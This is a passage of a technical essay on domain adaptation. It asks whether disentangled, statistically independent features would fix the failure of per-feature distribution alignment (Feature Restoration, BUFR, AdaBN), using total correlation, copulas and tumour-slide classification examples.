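# Disentangled representations as a remedy for dependent features in domain adaptation and generalisation

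## Domain shift, feature alignment and what dependent features are

Domain shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learns from and the data it is later used on. A common remedy is to adjust the model's internal features until their distribution on the new data matches their distribution on the original data. Matching each feature separately takes little computation, but it ignores how the features vary together, and the model's predictions may depend on that. Some researchers have therefore proposed learning features that are statistically independent, usually called disentangled representations. Researchers use both "matching" and "disentangled" in more than one sense, and the case for the proposal depends on which sense is meant.

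### A tumour classifier in a new hospital

Suppose a hospital trains a neural network to recognise breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The network classifies small patches of digitised tissue slides as "tumour" or "no tumour". A second hospital, which has a different scanner, wants to use the network.

Researchers can test this case on Camelyon17, a dataset of real tissue slides from five hospitals. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, uses patches of 96 by 96 pixels as inputs and treats each hospital as a separate domain, meaning a source of data with its own distribution. Hospitals can differ in their patients, how they stain the tissue and how they scan it.

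The loss of accuracy can be large. In *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier at one hospital, where it reached 99.3% accuracy. It averaged 55.8% at the other four, where guessing would give about 50%. Training on several hospitals does not remove the problem. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a classifier trained on three of the hospitals scored 96.6% on held-out patches from those three, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two.

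The scanner seems to account for much of this. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) compared detectors of dividing cells across four scanners, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. Detectors averaged 0.683 when trained and tested on images from the same scanner, and 0.325 when trained on images from one other scanner.

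This situation leads to two research problems. In domain adaptation, the developer has labelled patches from the source domain (the first hospital) and unlabelled patches from the target domain (the second), and adjusts the model to the target. This is the problem when the second hospital can send a batch of unlabelled slides. In domain generalisation, the developer has no target data in advance and trains on one or more domains, and the model has to work in a domain never seen in training. A vendor faces this problem when selling to hospitals without seeing their slides. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* that the lack of target data makes generalisation the harder problem, and that it is often the more realistic one.

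### Features and why developers align them

A network of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor g turns a patch x into a vector z = g(x), often with hundreds of coordinates, and the classifier h turns z into a label. A feature is one coordinate of z. One feature might respond to large nuclei and another to densely packed cells, though real features rarely match a single property so clearly. Training fits h to the vectors g produces at the source hospital. With another scanner, g may produce a different vector from the same tissue, and the rule in h then no longer fits.

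Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, studied Phikon-v2, a large network pretrained on tissue images. They clustered its features for Camelyon patches and measured how well the clusters matched hospital and tumour status, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The clusters scored 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for tumour status. Features from three hospitals whose slides came from the same scanner model formed a single group.

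Phikon-v2 was the least robust of the ten models they tested, but other models have the same problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites PathoROB, a benchmark on which 20 such models showed persistent sensitivity to differences between 34 medical centres. The same paper proposes fine-tuning a model on slides that show corresponding tissue under many stains and scanners, pulling the features of matching patches together. This raised the PathoROB robustness score of all seven models tested. The method needs matched images, but they need not come from the hospital where the model will be used.

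Aligning distributions asks for less. No patch needs a counterpart in the other hospital; only the overall distribution of features has to agree. The theoretical case rests on a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it reads:

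target error ≤ source error + distance between the source and target distributions + λ*

Here λ* is the smallest combined error that any single classifier of the chosen type can reach on both domains. The developer can lower the source error with source labels, and the distance between feature distributions by changing g, which requires only unlabelled target data. Estimating λ* would require target labels, so developers usually assume it is small.

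The bound is also only an upper limit, and a measured distance between domains does not necessarily indicate how much performance will fall. Aubreville estimated the shift from how easily a classifier can tell two domains apart, but this estimate did not reflect the fall in detection scores.

### From single features to all features together

Two gaps lie between matched features and a classifier that works. The first runs from single features to the whole vector.

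A per-feature marginal is the distribution of a single feature on its own. The joint feature distribution, written p(z), is the distribution of all features together, including how they depend on one another. Per-feature alignment makes each marginal the same in the source and the target, but p(z) can still differ between them.

Two domains can match on every feature's marginal distribution and still have no feature vectors in common. Suppose each patch has two features, each either 0 or 1. At the source hospital the two features are always equal, with tumour patches at (1, 1), healthy patches at (0, 0), and each kind making up half the data. At the target hospital they always differ, with half the patches at (0, 1) and half at (1, 0). Each feature equals 1 half the time at both hospitals, so the marginals match. A classifier that adds the two features and predicts a tumour when the sum exceeds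 1 makes no errors at the source, but it labels every target patch healthy because every sum there is 1.

A method may align only the marginals because they take far fewer numbers to describe than the joint feature distribution. With B bins per feature, histograms of D features need B × D numbers for the marginals but B^D cells for the joint distribution. With 10 bins and 512 features, that is 5,120 numbers against 10^512. The size matters for Feature Restoration, the method of Eastwood and colleagues, because it adapts a model after the model has left the source hospital. The private patient data must stay at the hospital, so only a compact summary of the features can go with the model.

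They restrict the method to measurement shift, a domain shift caused by a change in how the data are recorded. Restoring the old features is enough to correct such a shift, but they concede that recovering the joint feature distribution from the marginals "cannot be guaranteed unless the features are independent", and they name disentanglement as a possible remedy for this first gap.

### Dependence, correlation and total correlation

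Two features are independent when their joint distribution is the product of their marginals, p(z₁, z₂) = p(z₁) p(z₂), and dependent otherwise. If they are independent, knowing the value of one gives no information about the other.

Correlation measures linear dependence, or how well a straight line predicts one feature from the other. If z₁ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and z₂ is its square, their correlation is zero even though z₁ determines z₂. A method that removes correlation can therefore leave a lot of dependence in place. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) notes that dependence in general is often called correlation.

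To put a number on dependence one needs a way to compare distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) log( p(z) / q(z) )

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous features. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. Total correlation applies it to the joint feature distribution and the product of its marginals:

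TC(z) = KL( p(z) ‖ p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_D) )

Total correlation is zero exactly when the features are independent. Despite its name, it measures all dependence, linear or not. For two features, it equals their mutual information, which is how much information one feature provides about the other.

In the invented example, the total correlation is 1 bit at both the source and target hospitals, because each feature completely determines the other. The pattern of dependence is opposite at the two hospitals, so equal total correlation in two domains is no evidence that their joint feature distributions agree. The exception is when total correlation is zero in both domains, because the marginals then determine the joint feature distribution.

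### From features to labels

The second gap is between p(z) and p(z, y), the joint distribution of features and label. Even if the developer matches p(z) perfectly, so that the target hospital's feature vectors have the same distribution as the source hospital's, a given vector may still go with a different diagnosis in each hospital.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *KL Guided Domain Adaptation*, write the two parts side by side. With S for source and T for target,

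KL( p_T(z, y) ‖ p_S(z, y) ) = KL( p_T(z) ‖ p_S(z) ) + E[ KL( p_T(y | z) ‖ p_S(y | z) ) ]

where E averages over the target's feature vectors. For a loss with an upper limit, they prove that the target loss is at most the training loss plus a constant times the square root of this sum. The first term needs only unlabelled data. The second compares how labels depend on features in the two domains, which takes target labels. With a single source domain and an unlabelled target, then, a developer can usually align only p(z).

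Zhao and colleagues built a small counterexample that shows the effect of the second term. The source inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half. The target inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. A single rule, label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, classifies both domains perfectly. A feature extractor that adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs spreads both domains evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The feature distributions p(z) then match exactly, but the labels are reversed. Any classifier that labels a feature value correctly for one domain labels it wrongly for the other, so the two error rates always add up to 1, and lowering the source error raises the target error. In the earlier bound, this alignment raises λ* from 0 to 1.

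This example has only one feature, so there is no dependence to remove, and independence cannot help with the second gap. That gap is less serious under measurement shift, because a tissue's diagnosis does not depend on which scanner records it, but matching the distributions still does not guarantee that each patch recovers its original features.

The term "marginal" is used in two senses. Nguyen and colleagues use "marginal alignment" for aligning the whole of p(z), which is marginal because it leaves out the label. Feature Restoration uses "marginals" for the distributions of single features. A warning that aligning marginals is not enough may therefore refer either to the missing label or to the missing dependence between features.

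### Two meanings of "disentangled"

A factor of variation is a real property that generates the data, such as the size of the nuclei or the strength of the stain. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) traces the most common definition of disentanglement to Bengio and colleagues. Under this definition, which combines two separate properties, a representation should separate the distinct, independent factors, with each feature sensitive to one factor and fairly insensitive to the rest.

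Statistical independence is a property of the features alone, and total correlation measures how far the features are from being independent. Axis alignment also depends on the factors of variation, because each feature must encode exactly one of them. Träuble and colleagues use "disentangled" only for axis alignment, which they formally define as the property that changing one factor changes only one feature.

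A representation can have either property without the other. Suppose nucleus size and stain strength are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. If one feature is their sum and the other is their difference, the features are also independent, but each mixes both factors. Träuble and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, using body height and foot length. A representation with one feature for each would be perfectly axis-aligned, but the features would be strongly dependent because tall people tend to have long feet. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) gives an example from face photographs, in which women appear more often against warm backgrounds and men against cold ones. A method that looks for independent groups of features then cannot separate gender from background.

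Per-feature alignment requires the features to be statistically independent. Axis-aligned features are still dependent when the underlying factors are, which may well be the case in the tumour example. If a tumour both enlarges the nuclei and packs the cells more densely, a feature that captures only nuclear size and one that captures only cell density will rise and fall together.

Heavily dependent features can still get a high DCI score, the most common score for disentanglement. As Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *DCI-ES*, computing the score involves training a probe to predict the true factors from the features, then measuring whether each feature matters for only one factor (disentanglement), whether each factor depends on only one feature (completeness) and how accurate the predictions are (informativeness). The score measures axis alignment and requires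 data whose true factors are known.

### The positions

Researchers disagree about how to handle dependent features. The direct approach is to make them independent, either while learning the representation or by penalising dependence in a classifier, so that matching the marginals is enough to match p(z). A less ambitious approach only separates the factors that all domains share from those specific to one domain, such as the scanner's colour cast, and allows the shared factors to depend on each other. Other methods keep the dependence and match it across domains, for instance by aligning the features' covariances as well as their means.

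The most radical position is to drop the assumption that the factors are independent. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, define factors by their separate effects on the observation, and *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) takes a similar approach. The aim is identifiability, a guarantee that the true factors can be recovered from the data up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. The recovered factors may be as dependent as the real ones, so the first gap remains for anyone who aligns them one at a time.

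## Aligning features one at a time: Feature Restoration and the remedy its authors proposed

Per-feature alignment is older than Feature Restoration, and its first versions were cruder. They rely on batch normalisation, a standard layer in image networks that rescales each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. During training, the layer computes both over small batches of images and keeps running averages of them. A trained network therefore already stores an approximate mean and standard deviation for each source feature.

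Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, proposed AdaBN, which replaces each feature's source mean and variance in every batch-normalisation layer with values computed by running the target images through the network. The weights do not change. On Office-31, a benchmark of 31 kinds of object in shop pictures, camera photographs and webcam images, average accuracy rose from 75.5% to 76.7%.

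They considered treating the features jointly but decided against it for practical reasons. A batch usually holds fewer images than there are features, so the covariance matrix has no inverse, and even if it had one, computing it in every layer would be slow. Adding a covariance-matching method to AdaBN gained another 0.5 points.

Ishii and Sugiyama (2021), in *Source-free Domain Adaptation via Distributional Alignment by Matching Batch Normalization Statistics*, went further and retrained the feature extractor. They treat each feature as a one-dimensional Gaussian and minimise the average KL divergence between its source and target distributions, keeping the classifier fixed. A second loss term encourages confident but varied predictions. They justify the matching with a bound like the one in the previous section, which uses the distance between whole feature distributions. If that distance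 is measured as a KL divergence, the per-feature divergences are guaranteed to add up to it only when the features are independent in both domains. The gap between matching the marginals and matching the joint distribution therefore predates the use of histograms.

### How Feature Restoration works

Eastwood and colleagues found that features are often far from Gaussian, so a mean and variance don't fully describe them. In their character-recognition network, many features were heavily skewed. In their object-recognition network, many had two peaks, which they interpret as "detected" and "not detected". Impulse noise tended to merge the two peaks into one with a similar mean, so comparing means would reveal little to correct. Feature Restoration uses histograms instead, and the survey *Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) lists this extension to non-Gaussian features as its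 difference from methods that match batch statistics.

The method assumes measurement shift. Each sample has some underlying content L, such as the tissue itself, and each domain has its own measurement process m that turns L into an image. The label depends only on L. What one would like is a target extractor g_T that gives the same features the source extractor would have given for the same tissue:

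g_T( m_T(L) ) = g_S( m_S(L) ) for every L

Nobody can train on this equation directly, because the two hospitals have no tissue in common. The procedure works with distributions instead:

1. Train the extractor g and the classifier h on labelled source data in the ordinary way.
2. Run the source data through the network again and store a histogram for each of the D features and each of the K logits. A logit is the score h gives to one class before it converts the scores to probabilities.
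3. In the target domain, run a batch of unlabelled images through the network and compute the same histograms over the same ranges.
4. Adjust the weights of g to bring the target histograms closer to the stored ones, keep h unchanged, and repeat with the next batch.

Step 4 uses soft binning, which shares each value among nearby bins so that the counts change smoothly. An ordinary histogram would not work, because a small change to a feature usually leaves it in the same bin, and the loss would then give gradient descent no direction to move in. The experiments used eight bins per feature, spread between the smallest and largest values seen on the source.

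The loss adds up the mismatches:

loss = Σ_d SKL( π_d^S , π_d^T ) + Σ_k SKL( ρ_k^S , ρ_k^T )

Here π_d is the histogram of feature d, ρ_k is the histogram of logit k, and SKL is the KL divergence averaged over both directions, SKL(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ q) + ½ KL(q ‖ p).

Feature Restoration stores only marginal histograms because they require B × D numbers, while a joint histogram would require B^D. For CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the stored histograms take up 0.02 MB, compared with 49 MB for the model (a ResNet-18 network) and 150 MB for the source data.

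This argument rules out a joint histogram but not every summary of dependence. The means and covariances of ResNet-18's 512 features are about 132,000 numbers, or half a megabyte, which is around 1% of the model's size. Eastwood and colleagues object to a joint Gaussian because the computation for each update grows with the square of the number of features.

The logit term also lets the method detect slightly more dependence between features than its description suggests. A logit is a weighted sum of features, and the distribution of a sum depends on how its terms vary together. In the earlier example of two binary features, their sum is 0 or 2 at the source hospital and always 1 at the target. A histogram of the sum would therefore show a mismatch that the two feature histograms do not. With K classes, Feature Restoration checks the K sums that the classifier uses. Dropping the logit term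 reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 86.7% on corrupted images in 10 classes, and from 65.5% to 62.3% on corrupted images in 100 classes. Some of that loss may come from failing to detect dependence, but the logits also add other constraints, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

The last part of the method is the order of training. If all the layers train at once, the later ones may change even when they don't need to. A blurred or brightened image should only require new detectors for edges and simple patterns, and the rest of the network can then stay as it was. Bottom-Up Feature Restoration (BUFR) therefore trains the first block of layers for several passes over the data, then the first two blocks together, and so on up the network, using the same loss throughout.

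### Results

The most informative experiments use EMNIST-DA, which Eastwood and colleagues built because several methods already did well on the older digit benchmarks. It has 47 classes of handwritten characters and 13 shifts, including blur, fog, inverted colours and new backgrounds. A small five-layer network reached 89.4% accuracy on unshifted characters. The table gives its accuracy on the shifted ones, averaged over five runs. The paper uses "sky", the shift on which AdaBN did worst, as its example of a severe shift.

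| What the method matches | Average of 13 shifts | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no adaptation) | 29.5% | 3.8% |
| Means and variances, without retraining (AdaBN) | 46.2% | 3.7% |
| One Gaussian per feature | 51.8% | 4.8% |
| One joint Gaussian with full covariance | 67.9% | 29.8% |
| Histograms (Feature Restoration) | 74.4% | 15.3% |
| Histograms, trained bottom-up (BUFR) | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| Training with target labels, for comparison | 86.8% | 85.7% |

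On CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 corruptions to small photographs in 10 classes, the unadapted model scored 57.8%. AdaBN raised this to 80.4%, Feature Restoration to 87.2% and BUFR to 89.4%, slightly above the 88.4% from training with target labels. The authors attribute BUFR's lead over training with target labels to the regularising effect of bottom-up training. BUFR's largest gain over training all layers together was on impulse noise, where it scored 89.3% compared with 76.6%.

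Results differed on Camelyon17, the tissue-slide dataset and the only real measurement shift in the set. AdaBN alone raised accuracy at the four new hospitals from 55.8% to 84.0%. With 500 unlabelled patches per class, Feature Restoration and BUFR reached 89.0% and 89.1%, compared with 86.4% for the best competing method. With more than 15,000 per class, this advantage disappeared. BUFR scored 89.7%, while pseudo-labelling, which trains the model on its own predictions, scored 90.6%. Bottom-up training, which was important on EMNIST-DA, made almost no difference on Camelyon17.

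All these figures are somewhat optimistic for a real deployment, where the hospital would have no labels. For every method, the experimenters chose the learning rate on a labelled validation set from the target domain, as is common in this literature.

### The cost of ignoring dependence

The cleanest comparison in the table is between the two Gaussian rows. Only the joint one includes covariances, and it scores 16.1 points higher. The gap is widest on some of the harder shifts, such as a grass background, where accuracy rises from 5.9% to 52.7%, and inverted colours, where it rises from 14.1% to 64.4%. On shot noise, the mildest shift, the two are level. So ignoring even linear dependence can greatly reduce accuracy. However, the joint version measures the KL divergence from target to source, while Ishii and Sugiyama's formula measures it from source to target, so covariance may not be the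 only difference.

However, Feature Restoration (the histogram row) beats the joint Gaussian on 12 of the 13 shifts, even though it ignores covariances except as they affect the logits. On this benchmark, matching the shape of each feature's distribution helped more than matching the covariances. No row combines the two, though that result would be useful.

Sky is the one exception, but it is weak evidence for covariance because both methods fail there and their scores, 29.8% and 15.3%, have standard deviations of 9.8 and 6.8 points across runs. The results with scarce data support covariance better. With 10 unlabelled examples per class, the joint Gaussian averaged 59.7% over all the shifts and the histograms 50.5%. The two were level at around 50 examples per class, and the histograms were ahead at 400.

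Bottom-up training raises accuracy on sky from 15.3% to 84.6% with the same histograms and the same loss. It removes most of the error that seemed to come from matching only marginals, without adding any information about dependence between features.

This result has at least two possible explanations, and accuracy cannot distinguish between them. One is that training all layers at once matched the histograms, but with the wrong combinations of features. Bottom-up training may have avoided this because the later layers stay close to their source weights and so go on combining their inputs as before. In that case, dependence between features was the problem, and BUFR preserved it indirectly. The other explanation is that training all layers at once got stuck during optimisation, and dependence had little to do with it.

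Measurements inside the network fit the first reading but do not establish it. On a shift with a crystal-patterned background, adapting only the first layer returned the distributions of individual units in all later layers to near their source values. On another shift, Feature Restoration moved the weights of every layer by similar distances, while BUFR mainly moved those of the early layers. A direct test, which the published comparison does not include, would also train the two Gaussian methods bottom-up and check whether the 16-point gap remains.

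It is also unclear how much independent features could improve accuracy. On EMNIST-DA, BUFR is within 0.7 points of training with target labels, so they could hardly improve on it. For Camelyon17, the paper reports no score for training with target labels or for the joint Gaussian, so it doesn't show how far accuracy could rise above 90% or whether dependence limits it. The joint Gaussian would also be hard to apply to a larger network. The small character network has 128 features and the batches hold 256 images. ResNet-18 has 512 features, so with the same batch size its covariance matrix would have no inverse, the same obstacle that deterred Li and colleagues in 2016.

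### When the mix of classes changes

Matching feature distributions also assumes that the two domains contain the classes in similar proportions. If one hospital sees far more tumours than another, its features should have a different distribution, and forcing the two distributions to match would do harm.

Eastwood and colleagues tested Feature Restoration on VisDA-C, where the source images are synthetic and the target images are real photographs. The class proportions also differ, with cars making up 8% of the source and 19% of the target. Feature Restoration scored 73.7%, compared with 82.9% for SHOT, a method that retrains the extractor for confident and varied predictions. After they equalised the classes, the scores were 82.8% and 85.0%, so most of the deficit came from the class proportions. They attribute the rest to VisDA-C not being a measurement shift, because some features that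 work on real photographs have to be learned afresh. Neither the class proportions nor the need for new features involves dependence between features.

*Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) presents a later, related method designed for changing class proportions. It adapts a model as target images arrive, when one batch may consist mostly of a few classes. In this setting, recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics on each batch, as AdaBN does for a whole domain, raised the error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 43.5% to 75.7%. The method instead stores the source mean and variance of each channel (the output of one detector across the image) and pulls every batch back towards them, adjusting only a scale and an offset per channel. This lowered the error to 28.1%, or to 24.3% with an added term that rewards confident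 predictions.

The paper describes BUFR as related in philosophy. The paper's own loss is simpler than BUFR's, with two numbers per channel instead of a histogram and no term for how channels vary together. How well it works is one more sign that limiting what adaptation may change can make up for a crude description of the features. This doesn't show that dependence is harmless, because the paper includes no comparison with a version that matches covariances.

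### The remedy

Eastwood and colleagues found that aligning marginals was often sufficient, though they concede that only independent features would guarantee this. They propose encouraging independence in the source domain, before storing the histograms, so that the marginals "better capture the joint".

They did not develop this proposal further or test it. They trained all their source models in the ordinary way, without making the features more independent before adapting them.

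Feature Restoration cites two works for its proposed remedy, disentangled representations, but they concern different properties. The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues is a generative model whose training pushes its features towards independence. The 2018 paper by Eastwood and Williams introduced the DCI score, which measures axis alignment. Only independence would close the gap that Feature Restoration describes.

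The remedy would also remove one of the method's advantages. Feature Restoration leaves source training unchanged, so a hospital or company can apply it to an existing model with only one more pass over the source data. Encouraging independence means changing how the source model is trained, before anyone knows which shift will occur. The features must also be independent on the target data. Step 4 retrains the extractor on that data, and the loss allows the new features to have the right marginals while still depending on one another.

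An example in the paper's appendix, used there only to show where matching marginals fails, illustrates a further limit. Suppose L follows a standard Gaussian distribution in several dimensions, the quantity to predict is its first coordinate, and the new measurement system rotates L. Every feature that is a projection of the data has the same distribution as before, so the histograms already match and the method has nothing to correct, but the predictor now uses the wrong coordinate. Even the joint distribution is unchanged. The method fails even though the coordinates are independent before and after the rotation, as the proposed remedy requires.

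## What independence between features would fix and what it would not

If the remedy that Eastwood and colleagues proposed had worked perfectly, the features at the source hospital would have been independent. The target features could still have depended on one another, but the best argument for the remedy is that we could then say exactly how large an error remains once the histograms match.

### The error left after the marginals match

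Write p for the source distribution of the features, q for the target distribution, and p_d and q_d for the marginals of feature d. The mismatch to remove is KL(q ‖ p), the part of Nguyen and colleagues' bound that needs no target labels. If the source features are independent, p(z) is the product of its marginals, so

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ log q(z) − Σ_d log p_d(z_d) ]

where E_q averages over the target's feature vectors. Adding and subtracting Σ_d log q_d(z_d) inside the bracket splits this into two parts:

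KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ log q(z) − Σ_d log q_d(z_d) ] + Σ_d E_q[ log q_d(z_d) − log p_d(z_d) ]

= TC(q) + Σ_d KL(q_d ‖ p_d)

Per-feature alignment reduces the sum over features to zero, leaving TC(q), the total correlation of the target features. *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Cook, 2025) proves the identity for the case where all source features share one distribution, but the argument works without that restriction.

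TC(q) depends only on the target, so the second hospital could check the match without any patient data from the first. To do so, it would have to estimate total correlation from samples, which is hard with hundreds of features. It could also add TC(q) to the adaptation loss, which goes further than Eastwood and colleagues suggested. Minimising that loss would match the whole joint feature distribution, even though the source hospital had shared only B × D numbers.

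In practice features are at best nearly independent. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, shows how near they have to be. Once the marginals match, the probabilities that p and q give to any event differ by at most

√( TC(p) / 2 ) + √( TC(q) / 2 )

with total correlation in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If labels depend on features in the same way in both domains, a classifier's error rates can differ by no more than this. With a total correlation of 0.02 nats in each domain, the limit is 20 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most two points, each would have to be 0.0002 nats. This is a worst case and most classifiers would do better, but it is a demanding standard for a vector of 512 features, because small dependences add up.

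Removing the dependence between pairs of features would not be enough either. One of Cook's examples draws three items without replacement from a set of six, two of each of three types. Each draw on its own is equally likely to give any type, so the marginals match those of independent draws, and the whole divergence of 0.248 bits is total correlation. Pairwise dependence accounts for 0.189 bits, and the remaining 0.059 bits come from dependence that involves all three draws together.

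### What dependence in the source adds

When the source features are dependent, the remaining error has a different form. To write it down, one has to separate the dependence from the marginals. Replace each feature value by its rank, meaning the fraction of values of that feature that lie below it. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original distribution was, so they carry no information about the marginals. The joint distribution of the ranks is the copula. Lopez-Paz, Hernández-Lobato and Schölkopf (2013), in *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Non-Parametric Copulas*, describe it as the factor that corrects the product of the marginals when the features are not independent:

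p(z) = p₁(z₁) … p_D(z_D) · c_p(u₁, …, u_D)

Here u_d is the rank of z_d and c_p is the copula density. By Sklar's theorem (1959), every joint distribution has a copula. For independent continuous features, c_p equals 1 everywhere.

If the marginals of p and q match, they cancel in the ratio q(z) / p(z), and only the copulas are left:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL( c_q ‖ c_p )

*Copula Variational Bayes inference via information geometry* (2018) gives this result and notes that it reduces to mutual information when the second copula is the one for independent features. For more than two features, this mutual information is the total correlation, as in the identity above. If the source features are dependent, the second hospital therefore needs c_p as well as the histograms.

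Copulas also show which repairs can change the dependence between features. An increasing transformation of a single feature preserves the ranks of its values, so it cannot change the copula. AdaBN only shifts and rescales each feature within a layer, and therefore leaves the dependence between that layer's features unchanged. Feature Restoration retrains the extractor, which can make the dependence better or worse.

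Independence in the source also helps while the marginals still differ, because TC(q) does not involve the source marginals and the two terms of the identity therefore stay separate. With a dependent source, the copula term also changes with the marginals. *Variational Gaussian Copula Inference* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2015) describes the consequence in a different setting, approximating a complicated distribution by a simpler one. If the approximation treats dependent variables as independent, minimising the total KL divergence generally gives the wrong marginals.

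A copula cleanly separates the dependence between features from their marginals only when the features are continuous. Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, points out that for discrete variables the copula is not unique and depends on the marginals. This matters for networks that set negative values to zero, because many of their features are exactly zero for a large share of inputs. For tables of discrete values, *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors* (2019) recommends odds ratios instead, which together with the marginals determine every cell. The identity for independent sources does not require a copula and also holds for discrete features.

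### An example with two binary features

Suppose each patch has two features that are either 0 or 1, and the label in the source domain equals the first feature. A classifier that uses this feature makes no errors there. A new scanner may flip the feature, so that tissue that gave 0 now gives 1 and vice versa. The table compares four cases, with divergences in nats.

| Source features | Change in the target | Sum of marginal KLs | KL(q ‖ p) | Target error |
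|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | First feature flipped | 0 | 1.76 | 100% |
| Independent, each 1 half the time | Features become dependent, no flip | 0 | 0.37 | 0% |
| Independent, each 1 half the time | First feature flipped | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Independent, first feature 1 in 30% of patches | First feature flipped | 0.34 | 0.34 | 100% |

The dependent source has probability 0.45 on each equal pair, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 0.05 on each unequal pair. The flip exchanges these probabilities. Each feature is still 1 half the time, so the alignment loss is zero and adaptation has nothing to correct. Feature Restoration's logit histograms would not help either, because this classifier's logits depend only on the first feature. The joint feature distribution, however, has changed a lot. The target puts 0.9 of its probability where the source has 0.05 per cell and 0.1 where the source has 0.45,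 so

KL(q ‖ p) = 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 0.8 ln 9 = 1.76 nats

In terms of odds ratios, the source value is 81 and the target value is 1/81.

Suppose instead that the source features are independent, with probability 0.25 in every cell, and the target has the 0.45/0.05 pattern without a flip. The marginals match again, but the target features still have a total correlation of 0.37 nats, so independence in the source alone is not enough. The classifier here is unaffected because it ignores the second feature. If a classifier misclassified exactly the patches where both features are 1, its error rate would rise from 25% to 45%.

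The flip is more troubling when both domains have 0.25 in every cell. It exchanges equal numbers, so even the joint feature distribution stays the same, and no comparison of feature distributions could reveal that every prediction is wrong. With the dependent source, comparing joint distributions would have revealed the flip. Independence makes the joint feature distribution easy to match, but it also removes this way of detecting the error.

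An uneven marginal can reveal that a feature has been flipped. If the first feature is 1 in 30% of source patches, the flip raises this to 70%, and adaptation can then undo the mismatch in the histogram. A simple flip would therefore show up in the heavily skewed features of Eastwood and colleagues' character network. Skewness does not reveal every exchange, though, because two independent features that are each 1 in 30% of patches can swap roles without changing any distribution.

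### Matched distributions with changed meanings

Mathematicians call a rearrangement of this kind a measure-preserving automorphism, an invertible map that moves individual values but leaves their distribution unchanged. Reflecting a Gaussian about its mean is one example. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, study the problem for methods that translate data from one domain to another by matching distributions. In their example, the task is to turn handwritten digits into rotated versions of the same digits, but methods that rely on matching alone turn a 7 into a different digit.

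Continuous features are more exposed than binary ones. However skewed a continuous feature's distribution is, some map always reverses the order of its values while preserving the distribution. This map sends the value with rank 0.1 to the value with rank 0.9, and so on. A change of sign would show up in a skewed histogram, but a flexible extractor could learn the reversing map.

Independent features can still be mixtures of other independent features. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes a construction that transforms each feature into a standard Gaussian, rotates the resulting vector, and then undoes the first transformation. The joint distribution does not change, so the new features are still independent, but each combines several old ones. This extends Eastwood and colleagues' rotation example beyond Gaussian data.

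Dependent features are still not safe. The same paper notes that no fixed distribution of the factors, independent or not, is enough to identify them. Dependence rules out some simple errors, such as the flip in the first case of the table, but a flexible enough extractor can usually find another rearrangement. How much the lost clue matters therefore depends on what adaptation is allowed to change.

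Experimenters can measure the problem with artificial shifts because they have both versions of each image. Eastwood and colleagues compared the features of the same character before and after a shift. Averaged over the EMNIST-DA shifts, the distance between them was 3.2 without adaptation, 1.8 after Feature Restoration and 1.2 after BUFR, its bottom-up version. Both methods match the same histograms, so the histograms alone do not determine how well individual features recover. Some of the remaining distance may also come from histograms that still differ.

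A small amount of paired data can determine the mapping from source to target when the distributions alone do not. Shrestha and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a single source sample paired with its true target counterpart is enough. The main condition is sparsity, which requires every source coordinate to be the only influence shared by some group of target coordinates.

1. Choosing the sparsest possible map rules out mixing and leaves only reorderings and separate transformations of each coordinate.
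2. Matching the distributions reduces the transformations to a finite number.
3. The pair removes the rest, because an order-reversing map leaves only one value in place and a randomly drawn sample almost never has that value.

For images of 128 by 128 pixels, they report that up to ten pairs usually gave sensible results. The theorem concerns maps between two kinds of data, not a classifier's features, but the idea suits a change of scanner unusually well because a laboratory can scan the same slide on both scanners. An older approach matches distributions separately for each value of an attribute, such as the label, but it needs that attribute for every sample in both domains.

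### When matched features go with the wrong labels

Changed meanings do harm because they change which labels go with a feature vector. A second upper bound from Zhao and colleagues shows this more directly than the one with λ*. Leaving out sampling terms, it reads:

target error ≤ source error + distance between p(z) in the two domains + disagreement between the labelling rules

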